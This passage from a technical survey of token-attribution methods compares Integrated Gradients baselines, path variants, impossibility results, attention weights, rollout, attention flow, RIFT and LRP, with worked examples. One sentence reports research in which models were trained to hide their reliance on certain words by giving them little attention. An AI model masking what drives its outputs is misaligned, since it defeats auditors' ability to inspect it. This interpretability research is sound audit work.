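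De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, point out that hiding a word by multiplying its embedding by zero assumes that the zero vector carries no information, which they doubt. When they ran IG on a BERT model that had to find where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, they could see no pattern in the scores and suspected that the zero baseline was the cause. This is weak evidence, since it is one example and scattered scores might accurately reflect the model. Their own method learns a baseline vector by training it together with a small network that replaces as many tokens as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same. The learned vector is a good filler for words the model can do without, but it depends on the texts used to train it.

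The padding token fills out shorter texts so that a model can process several at once. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects to using it as a baseline because its embedding is untrained and so might lie close to some word by chance. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suspect instead that training may have changed the embedding. Models normally ignore padding because the software blocks attention to those positions, so a padding vector that the model can attend to is an unusual input whether or not it was trained.

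Both papers prefer the mask token, which BERT-type models see during training in place of randomly chosen words. Enguehard argues that this should leave its embedding about as close to one word as to any other. However, BERT learns to treat a mask as a missing word to predict from context, not as the absence of a word. Most words are also still present in the training sentences, whereas the IG baseline usually consists only of masks.

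An unknown-word token is a similarly appealing baseline because it stands for a word whose identity is missing. But tokenisers that build rare words from pieces seldom produce it, so its embedding may have had little training.

The last common baseline is the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary. For a linear model, this gives a clear comparison with the average word. For a non-linear model, the output at the average embedding can be far from the average output, and there may be no actual word near that embedding.

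### How a baseline can reverse the scores

A linear model has no saturation and no interactions between tokens, so any problem with its attributions must come from the baseline b. Let f = w · e₁ + w · e₂, where the two tokens contribute w · e₁ = 2 and w · e₂ = 3. The gradient is w everywhere, so the IG score of token i is w · (eᵢ − b).

| Baseline | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum | f(x) − f(baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
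| w · b = 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 − 0 |
| w · b = 2.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 5 − 5.6 |

With the second baseline, the sign of token 1's score flips. Ranking tokens by the absolute value of their scores now puts token 1 first, although it contributed less. The scores satisfy completeness in both rows, so checking the total finds no error. Both rows are also correct as comparisons, because token 1 does add less to the output than the vector b would.

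The signed order stays the same in this example, since token 2 scores 1 higher in both rows. The model applies the same weights at both positions, so a shared baseline lowers both scores by the same amount. If the weights differed between positions, even the signed order could change.

The zero vector has another problem, which Kindermans and colleagues raised for image models. Suppose a second model stores every embedding with a fixed vector s added to it and subtracts s before its first layer. The two models give the same output for every text. But the zero vector in the second model corresponds to −s in the first, so IG from zero gives token i a score of w · (eᵢ + s). If w · s = −2.8, the scores are −0.8 and 0.2 again. The two models therefore get different explanations, even though they differ only in how they store embeddings.

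This argument applies to zero but not to the other candidates. The embeddings of the mask and padding tokens shift by s along with the rest, and so does the average embedding, so scores that use any of them as the baseline stay the same. Gradient norms don't change either, but Gradient×Input does, because it implicitly uses zero as its baseline. A defender of the zero vector could reply that nobody trains models with shifted embeddings, and that ordinary training gives zero a meaning by shortening the embeddings of unimportant words. Researchers can check the second claim for a particular model by comparing the lengths of its embeddings.

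### The output at the baseline

Because the scores add up to f(x) − f(b), people can read them as shares of the output only if f(b) is close to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking this. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured the output for baselines of different lengths:

| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
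| All padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

If a 100-token review had an output of 3, its scores would add up to 2.93 with the mask baseline but 1.88 with padding. For very short texts, neither baseline gives an output close to zero.

Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, ran a similar comparison on a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. The zero vector gave the output nearest to zero at almost every text length. The mask baseline gave a fairly constant output further from zero. The outputs for padding and the average embedding peaked on short texts and levelled off at high values on long ones. Which baseline is closest to neutral evidently depends on the model.

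A baseline can also be informative even when its output is near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a picture of a microscope could be altered very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is exactly zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly describe the microscope. For language models, a near-zero output is a doubtful criterion when the target is a single logit, because the zero point of logits is arbitrary. The difference between two logits is a better target, because zero then means the model favours neither token.

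### Paths closer to real text

IG evaluates the model along a straight line from b to x, at vectors that match no word. Sanyal and Ren proposed Discretized IG (DIG) in 2021 to avoid this. DIG replaces the line with a path whose intermediate points lie close to words in the vocabulary. Sinha Roy and Kundu object that these points can be unevenly spaced and can stray far from both the word and the baseline.

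Their version, Uniform Discretized IG (UDIG), first places evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the actual word. It then finds the words nearest each point and picks one as an anchor. Every coordinate has to lie between its values at the baseline and at the actual word, so the method changes any coordinate of the anchor that falls outside this range. The final points are therefore near words but usually don't coincide with them.

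The detour makes the sum less accurate. Across their experiments, the median gap between the sum of the scores and f(x) − f(b) was 30% to 110% for DIG and 15% to 31% for UDIG. Both are well above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues aimed for with the straight line.

Enguehard sees a different problem in how IG moves all the words from baseline to input at once. Along the path, every word is partway between the two, so the model processes sentences whose meaning may have little to do with the original. Sequential IG moves one word at a time. For each word, the baseline is the original sentence with only that word masked, and the path runs from there to the full sentence.

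Most of the tests of these methods use sentiment classifiers. A common measure is comprehensiveness, which is how far the prediction falls after the removal of the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, so higher is better. Enguehard compared the methods on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa with three sets of film reviews, once with padding as the baseline token and once with the mask. The results for BERT were:

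| Reviews and baseline | IG | DIG | Sequential IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, padding | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.393 |
| SST2, mask | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |
| IMDB, padding | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.352 |
| IMDB, mask | 0.302 | 0.207 | 0.364 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, padding | 0.201 | 0.267 | 0.360 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, mask | 0.307 | 0.293 | 0.390 |

DIG beat ordinary IG in all nine combinations of model and dataset when the baseline was the padding token, but lost in all nine when it was the mask token. Enguehard takes this reversal as evidence against the idea that the path should stay near real words, which the padding results alone would have supported.

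The mask baseline could have had an unfair advantage if the test also replaced deleted words with mask tokens. Gradient×Input can be used to check this, because it uses no baseline token and its scores should not depend on the choice of baseline. On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, its comprehensiveness is the same in both sets of results, but its log-odds score changes a good deal (for BERT, from −0.806 with padding to −0.438 with the mask). Apparently the log-odds test changed along with the baseline, while the comprehensiveness test did not. Only the comprehensiveness scores can therefore be used to compare the baselines, and on that measure IG scores better with the mask in all nine cases.

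The same figures cast doubt on UDIG's advantage. Sinha Roy and Kundu report that UDIG beat IG and DIG on nearly every measure, but they gave UDIG the mask baseline, and their SST2 results for IG and DIG nearly match Enguehard's results with padding. On DistilBERT and SST2, for example, UDIG reached a comprehensiveness of 0.389, compared with 0.248 for IG in the same paper. Ordinary IG with a mask baseline reached 0.445 in Enguehard's test, and it also scored higher than UDIG in the other five combinations of model and dataset that the two papers share. This comparison is rough because the papers may have used different samples of reviews, but UDIG's gain seems to come from the baseline and not from the path. On question answering, UDIG led IG by only about 0.01.

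Sequential IG did best in seven of the nine combinations with the mask baseline. However, by completeness, its scores for the entries of word i add up to the leave-one-out score, which is f(x) minus the output with word i masked. Enguehard then divides all the scores by a common factor, which doesn't affect their ranking. Sequential IG therefore uses dozens of gradient computations per word to approximate a number that one extra run of the model gives exactly. It took about five days on a single GPU to process 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT.

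Sequential IG therefore shares the weakness of leave-one-out. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), it gives both inputs a score of zero, because the function stays at 1 when either input goes from 0 to 1 with the other held at 1. The similarity to leave-one-out makes its good results on comprehensiveness less surprising, since that test measures the effect of removing words and leave-one-out measures the same effect one word at a time.

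Aghababaei and colleagues reached different conclusions about both the baseline and the path. They tested IG on tweets, film reviews and personal stories with four baselines: zero, padding, the mask and the average embedding. The choice made little difference overall, but the mask was consistently the worst on comprehensiveness, a difference they judged statistically significant. The other three were about equally good. Sequential IG, which they ran from a zero baseline, took about ten times as long as IG and improved comprehensiveness only for texts of up to about ten tokens.

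The disagreement is hard to explain. Both papers tested RoBERTa models, so the architecture is not the reason. Enguehard's models classify sentiment, while Aghababaei and colleagues' model gives a graded rating, and the papers may also remove words differently. Aghababaei and colleagues used 300 points on the path and Enguehard used 50, but this probably matters little. When Enguehard raised the number from 50 to 250 for IG on BERT, the error in the total fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness rose only from 0.345 to 0.352. Until the disagreement is resolved, a result that holds for just one baseline token deserves little confidence.

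### Models that never see a missing word

Decoder-only models such as GPT-2 have no mask token. During training they predict each token from all the earlier ones, so they never learn a representation of a missing word. For these models, Enguehard suggests padding, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or the zero vector. But GPT-2 has no padding token either, so people who need one usually reuse the end-of-document token. That token has its own meaning, since the text after it is normally unrelated to the text before it.

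Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose to fix this during training. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore text in which a random share of the tokens has been replaced by a mask. The share ranges from almost none to almost all and varies separately for each block of text, so the model sees the mask in every position and every kind of context. They compute token attributions as IG scores with the mask embedding as the baseline.

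Madsen and colleagues describe this as a matter of validity, meaning that the changes used to define an attribution should be ones that occurred in the model's training. Steerling-8B meets this condition better than BERT because its training also included fully masked inputs.

Training with masked tokens covers the two ends of the IG path but not the points in between. In training, each position contains either a real token or the mask, so a vector 40% of the way from the mask to "companies" never occurs. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless describe the path as running through states that the model was trained on. Leave-one-out and Shapley values use only whole tokens and whole masks, so a trained mask supports those methods better than it supports IG.

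They define the ideal input attribution as the change in a logit when the mask replaces one token, which is leave-one-out again. If only that token moves along the path, the IG score equals this change, which could be computed with one extra run of the model. The score generally differs from the change if all the tokens move together.

The solution also requires control over training. Madsen and colleagues say that adding masks during fine-tuning can achieve something similar with weaker guarantees, but this changes the model, so the attributions would no longer explain the original. Auditors of an existing decoder-only model have to choose among baselines that the model never learned to treat as missing input.

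### What complete attributions cannot settle

Even with a perfect baseline, there would be a limit to what an auditor can learn from the scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves such a limit for every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, it gives each input the score that the input's own function would get alone. IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

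The theorem applies when someone uses a score to infer how the output would respond if one input changed within some distance of its current value, such as whether the output would go up or down, or change at all. It also requires that the baseline lie at least partly outside that range, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with many different behaviours outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition.

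Three functions of a single input x illustrate the proof. Each equals 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the actual input x = 1.

| Function | IG score | Slope just below x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 1 by x = ½, then stays flat | 1 | 0 |
| Rises to 2 by x = ½, then falls to 1 | 1 | −2 |

By completeness, the score is f(1) − f(0) = 1 in each case, so it can't show whether a small increase in x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The score can also change when the function's behaviour near the actual input does not. If the first function were −5 at the baseline but the same near x = 1, its score would be 6. The same problem arises in models with many inputs because, by linearity, adding any function of the other inputs doesn't affect this score.

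Suppose an auditor uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "the output rises with this input" and "the output falls". For each hypothesis, consider the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models that fit it. An auditor who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets ½ for each, a total of 1. By the theorem, no rule based only on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total. In particular, a positive score does not imply that increasing the input would raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the model ignores the input. People do draw such conclusions; for example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

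This worst-case result shows that any given rule would fail on some possible model, not that it would fail on a trained transformer. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for random polynomials and in experiments on eight datasets of tables and images, but they didn't test text. Their proof assumes continuous inputs, though they say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values.

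The theorem also applies to DIG and UDIG, which change the path, because any path from b to x gives each input the same score when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input. It does not apply to the plain gradient or to leave-one-out, because neither is complete. The gradient reliably describes how the model responds to very small changes in the input. IG scores are not guaranteed to do this, however small the change, because they also depend on the model's behaviour far away at the baseline. If the model is linear, IG scores do determine how it responds.

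For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs. An auditor who wants to know whether "companies" caused the model to predict "are" can replace it with "company" and compare the logits of "are" and "is". Each replacement takes one run and needs no baseline, but the auditor has to know which words to replace.

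## Attention weights compared with gradients

The model computes attention weights while making its prediction, without a baseline, replacement words or a backward pass. Each head also gives one positive number per token, so many people have read the weights directly as token attributions. In 2019 researchers began to argue about whether this is justified, often using gradients as the standard of comparison.

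### What one attention weight measures

At position i, a head outputs Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ. A weight of 0.55 on "companies" means that the value vector from that position is multiplied by 0.55 before it is added to the sum, in one head of one layer. The weight doesn't show how long the value vector is, and 55% of a very short vector adds almost nothing. It also doesn't show what the residual connection carries forward, or whether later layers ignore or reverse what the head added. The weights are the same whether someone asks why the model preferred "are" to "is" or "are" to "were".

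Attention weights are also harder to interpret after the first layer, because the vector at the position of "companies" already contains information from other words. And because BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, every pair of positions has 144 attention weights rather than one.

### Weak correlations and alternative weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied BiLSTMs, which are simpler than transformers. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text once in each direction and produces a vector hₜ at each word, which can carry information from the whole text. One attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier uses the average to make a prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should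 change the prediction.

Kendall's τ measures agreement between two scores as the share of word pairs in a text that they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means they agree on 70% of pairs. The table gives the average τ between attention and each measure, with a range where the average differs between the two predicted classes. The last column comes from a model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

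| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) also found only a modest correlation between attention weights and gradients in BiLSTMs. The correlation is much higher when each word is encoded separately, which supports Jain and Wallace's explanation. They argue that a BiLSTM computes attention over vectors that mix many words, while a heat map displays the weights as if they belonged to single words.

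The second test changed only the attention weights in the trained model. One version shuffled the weights 100 times. Another searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output probability by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model attended to "waste", but weights concentrated on "was" gave the same prediction. Such alternatives existed for many texts. The main exception was texts about patients whom the model classified as diabetic. In these texts a few words are decisive, and changing the weights changed the prediction.

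A little algebra shows why alternatives are so easy to find. If θ is the classifier's weight vector, the logit is

θ · Σₜ aₜhₜ = Σₜ aₜ(θ · hₜ).

Suppose the BiLSTM has encoded the review's negative sentiment equally at every word, so that θ · hₜ is always −4.6. Then any set of attention weights gives a logit of −4.6 and a probability of 0.01. The limit of 0.01 on changes in probability also allows large changes in the logit when the model is confident, because probabilities saturate. Weights that raised the logit from −8 to −4.6 would raise the probability only from 0.0003 to 0.01, which would still count as the same prediction.

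### What the alternative weights prove

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of its parameters. Jain and Wallace overwrote these weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that another explanation doesn't make the original one false.

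They first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics and from 0.942 to 0.934 on hockey against baseball, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes. They concluded that the news and sports datasets can't settle the question, since the models hardly need their attention there. When they retrained the models from different random starting points, the attention weights on negative diabetes cases varied a good deal even without an adversary.

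Next they trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. This was harder than overwriting the weights, but it worked. On IMDB, one such model had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, although the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their attention weights was 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.693. This shows that models with very different attention weights can make similar predictions. The original's weights could still be an accurate guide to how the original works, because the imitator has different parameters and may work differently.

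The last test in "Attention is not not Explanation" used attention weights to guide a small network that processes each word separately. On IMDB, the network's F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with weights from the original BiLSTM. It dropped to 0.700 with weights from a model trained to imitate the BiLSTM's predictions while attending to different words. The original weights evidently pick out informative words. But weights based on a list of sentiment words might also score well, so a good score is weak evidence that the BiLSTM relied on the words it attended to.

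*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes a result more damaging for auditors, in which Pruthi and colleagues trained models to give little attention to certain forbidden words while demonstrably still relying on them.

### Erasing attention weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some weights in the final attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. They tested models on topic classification and three sets of review ratings, with five or ten classes. In networks that attend over sentences, removing the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of texts neither removal changed the decision.

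They then removed weights from the top of a ranking downwards until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared rankings by attention, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and by the product of the two. In all 16 models whose word vectors included context, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without context, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which again suggests that mixing context into the word vectors causes the problem.

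Part of the gradient's advantage comes from its sign, which shows whether a position supports the decision or counts against it. Attention weights are high for any position that matters, and removing one that counts against the decision only strengthens the decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their test defines importance relative to the chosen class. But someone explaining a particular prediction cares about that class, so the gradient's advantage reflects a limitation of attention as well as the design of the test.

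Bastings and Filippova conclude that developers who want to know which input words mattered should use methods built for that purpose. Gradient-based scores follow the computation from the embeddings to the output and take one extra line of code. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse a particular method, and they list several problems with input attributions, including that deleting words can produce unnatural inputs.

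### Whether gradients are a fair standard

Disagreement with gradients counts against attention only if the gradients can be trusted, and Jain and Wallace say they don't regard gradients as ground truth. They represented each input word as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for that word and 0 for every other, and their gradient score was the absolute derivative with respect to the entry containing the 1. By the chain rule, this equals |gᵢ · eᵢ|, which is Gradient×Input without its sign. The score therefore uses the zero vector as an implicit baseline and has the problems that come with that baseline.

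They also held the attention weights constant when they took the derivative, because a heat map shows the attention actually paid and they wanted to know how the output responds while that attention stays the same. The gradient therefore misses any word that affects the output mainly by raising its own attention weight.

Low agreement is also normal among attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median Spearman correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For roughly normal data, a τ of 0.4 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.57. By this rough comparison, attention agreed with gradients at least as well as established methods agree with each other.

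Jain and Wallace found that gradients and leave-one-out usually agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. But both measures can give zero to words like "dreadful" and "unwatchable" when either word alone is enough for the prediction. If attention gives such words high weights, its disagreement with gradients and leave-one-out counts in its favour.

The case against attention is narrower without the comparisons to gradients, but still substantial. The leave-one-out correlations, between 0.05 and 0.44, show that attention in these BiLSTMs only weakly predicts the effect of removing a word. Serrano and Smith judged every ranking by the model's decisions, so their result doesn't depend on gradients being right. Pruthi and colleagues' models show that a network can use a word while giving it very little attention. Disagreement with gradients, however,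 doesn't show that attention picks out the wrong words.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer at the end. Bastings and Filippova note that equal attention weights badly damage a translation model, while random weights hardly affect text classifiers. The findings about alternative weights may therefore not carry over to transformers, which depend on attention throughout. The mixing of information between positions should be a worse problem in transformers, since it happens again in every layer.

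### Value vectors and attention sinks

One way to improve on raw attention weights is to include the value vector. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measure how much position j adds to a head's output at position i by the length ‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. By this measure, a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.3, less than the 0.8 from a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 4.

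Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found very large attention weights on punctuation and on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. They found that these tokens contributed little, because BERT gives them short vectors where it gives them large weights. The Spearman correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also reduces the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Vector length had a correlation of 0.75 with how rare a word is, compared with 0.06 for attention weight.

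Clark and colleagues suggested that heads put weight on separators when no position holds relevant information. A head's weights must always add up to 1, so the head can put them on a token that adds almost nothing to its output. Decoder-only models put a disproportionate share of attention on the first tokens of the input, which researchers call attention sinks. Every later position can attend to the first token, so it is a convenient place for unneeded weight.

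If heads put most of their attention on the first token, making it an attention sink, a heat map of raw attention would highlight that token for almost any prompt. A sink can affect a head's output even when its value vector adds nothing to it. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a first token whose value vector is zero and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other tokens. If deleting the first token leaves the other tokens' pre-softmax scores unchanged, their weights grow tenfold, and so does the head's output. The sink's norm-based score is zero, but leave-one-out could give it a high score unless another token becomes the sink.

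A norm still describes only one layer and doesn't depend on the target output. It also can't show whether two long vectors point in opposite directions and cancel.

### Rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace attention back through all the layers to the input. Their method, attention rollout, averages the weights over the heads of each layer and gives half the total weight to the residual connection:

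A = 0.5 × attention + 0.5 × identity.

It then multiplies all the layers' matrices together. For example, suppose a two-layer decoder reads "U.S. companies often" and must predict the next word. Each row below shows how much one position takes from the three positions in the layer beneath it, after adjusting for the residual connection.

| Reading position | "U.S." | "companies" | "often" |
|---|---|---|---|
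| Layer 1, "U.S." | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "companies" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "often" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, "often" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The raw attention in the last row was 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so "companies" got three times the weight of "U.S.". To find the rollout score of "U.S.", follow every route from the last position down to it and add up the products:

0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.25.

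The score of "companies" is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.27, and "often" gets the remaining 0.48. The two nouns now have almost equal scores because the vector at "companies" already contained some information from "U.S.".

Attention flow, the second method, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from the last position to each word. A route carries only as much as its narrowest pipe. "U.S." gets 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5 and "companies" gets 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which reverses their order.

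Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer encoder that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word with an unknown-word token and compared the effect on the prediction with the word's attention scores. In the last layer, raw attention had a Spearman correlation of 0.29 with these effects, rollout 0.71 and flow 0.70. But raw attention in the first layer, where each position holds only its own word, reached 0.69. On a DistilBERT sentiment model, none of the methods had a correlation above 0.14 with input gradients.

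Rollout would be exact if each layer only averaged its inputs in these proportions, but real layers transform the vectors, pass them through feed-forward blocks and use different heads for different purposes. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that in a decoder, where each position attends only to itself and earlier tokens, both methods favour the start of the input unless this is corrected.

### Attention multiplied by its gradient

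None of these scores depends on which output is being explained. Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduce this dependence in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020). They use layer-wise relevance propagation to give every attention weight a relevance score. They multiply this score by the gradient of the target output with respect to the weight, set negative products to zero and average over the heads. They then add the identity matrix for the residual connection and multiply the layers' matrices together, as in rollout. A simpler variant multiplies the gradient by the attention weight itself.

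In the one-layer classifier, attention times gradient is exactly what position t adds to the logit. The logit is Σₜ aₜ(θ · hₜ), so its gradient with respect to aₜ is θ · hₜ, and the product is aₜ(θ · hₜ). In a deep transformer, the product only estimates the position's contribution, because the layers above are not linear. It does avoid one source of error, since the gradient with respect to the attention weight doesn't pass through the saturated softmax that produced the weight.

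Setting negative products to zero produces cleaner heat maps, but a word that counts against the prediction then looks the same as one that has no effect. The later layers can still be saturated, so the gradient part of the score has some of the same faults as plain gradients.

### Scoring only the strongest route

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, explain why rollout and attention flow do badly in decoders. Information can move only forwards, so earlier tokens have more routes to the last position. In the two-layer example, "U.S." has three routes, "companies" has two and "often" has one. With 28 layers, the token just before the last has 28 routes and a token 100 places back has about 3 × 10²⁷. If all connections were equally strong, a token's attention flow score would grow in proportion to its distance from the end, and its rollout score would grow even faster. In the Qwen3 models they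 tested, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts.

Their own score uses only the best route, which is the one with the lowest total resistance. Each weight c in the adjusted matrices counts as an electrical connection with resistance 1/c, and the score is 1 divided by the total resistance along the route. The best route has resistance 1/0.3 + 1/0.7 = 4.76 for "companies" and 1/0.3 + 1/0.3 = 6.67 for "U.S."

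| Score | "U.S." | "companies" | "often" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, layer 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Rollout | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Attention flow | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| RIFT | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Jin and colleagues tested RIFT on three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Most of the 576 prompts were synthetic lookups, such as a list of records ("river: M") followed by a question about one of them. The other 128 were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. For each of 12 tokens in a prompt, they tried two random replacements of the same kind and averaged the absolute changes in the output. They specified the comparisons with rollout, attention flow and distance from the end before measuring these effects on the test prompts.

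RIFT's average Spearman correlation with the effects was between 0.52 and 0.68 across nine sets of prompts, while none of the three alternatives exceeded 0.37. Single substitutions are noisy, as the effects of two different substitutions for the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT ranked the answer word first in 55 of 64 prompts for one model and 60 of 64 for the other. None of the three alternatives ranked it first in more than 13.

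Gradient×Input reached only 0.18 to 0.33 on the synthetic prompts. Even the largest attention weight from the last position to a token, taken over all layers, did better, at about 0.38 to 0.52 according to the reported margins. Judged by the effect of a substitution, attention was the better guide here, contrary to what the 2019 comparisons assumed. However, the use of absolute effects would put Gradient×Input at a disadvantage if it kept its sign, and a substitution is a large change that a gradient may predict badly.

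The tasks also suit attention, because the model had to copy a letter or word from the prompt. In 94% to 100% of prompts, the best route for the token holding the answer moved between positions only once. On the synthetic prompts, simply marking the tokens of the relevant records gave correlations of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the remaining tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. A task that combines many weak cues, such as judging the tone of a long review, might not have one dominant route.

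Jin and colleagues name further limits. No prompt was longer than 307 tokens, every answer was a single token, and they didn't test versions of rollout and flow that correct for position. They offer a hypothesis for why the best route predicts influence but don't prove it. RIFT also needs the full attention matrices, which the fastest attention software doesn't return. Because RIFT never uses the target output, it can't show which tokens favoured "are" over "is" and which favoured "is" over "are".

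## Why Gradient×Input fails to add up in a transformer

In transformers, Gradient×Input generally violates conservation, the requirement that token scores add up to the explained output. People tend to read the scores as shares of that output, which is justified only if conservation holds. Without it, a score of 3 for "companies" when the explained logit difference is 5 doesn't mean that the word supplied three-fifths of the difference. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, used the framework of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to trace the failure to LayerNorm and the attention heads.

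### Passing relevance back through a linear layer

Bach and colleagues introduced LRP for image classifiers in 2015. It starts with the output score, called relevance, and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it, so the total should stay the same from layer to layer. For a linear layer zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, the epsilon rule is

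R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · R(zⱼ),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

A unit with inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2, and a bias of 1 has contributions of 6, −2 and 1, so z = 5. If the unit has a relevance of 10 and ε is zero, the inputs get 12 and −4, and the bias absorbs the remaining 2. Token scores therefore add up exactly to the output only if the network has no biases.

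Scores can be large even when relevance is conserved. If two inputs contribute 6 and −5.9, their sum z is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 is split into scores of 60 and −59. Setting ε to 0.1 halves the scores to 30 and −29.5, but they then sum to 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost.

Researchers used LRP on transformers before 2022. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used it to rank the attention heads of translation models and found that a few heads in each layer received far more relevance than the rest. But the original method had no rule for attention layers, as *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) points out, so anyone who applied it to a transformer had to choose one.

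### Gradient×Input as a relevance rule

Gradient×Input looks like a different kind of method, but it also passes relevance back layer by layer. Define the relevance of any number inside the network as that number times the derivative of the target output f with respect to it. The chain rule then gives

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ/yⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

for a layer with inputs x and outputs y. In a linear layer, ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ is the weight wᵢⱼ, and the formula becomes the epsilon rule with ε = 0. A ReLU passes its relevance on unchanged. In a ReLU network without biases, Gradient×Input is therefore a form of LRP, and its scores add up to the output.

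Biases can make the scores sum to less than the output, even in a very small network. The function min(1, x₁ + x₂), which gave two zero scores at (1, 1), equals 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1) the ReLU outputs zero, so the whole output comes from the constant 1, which receives all the relevance.

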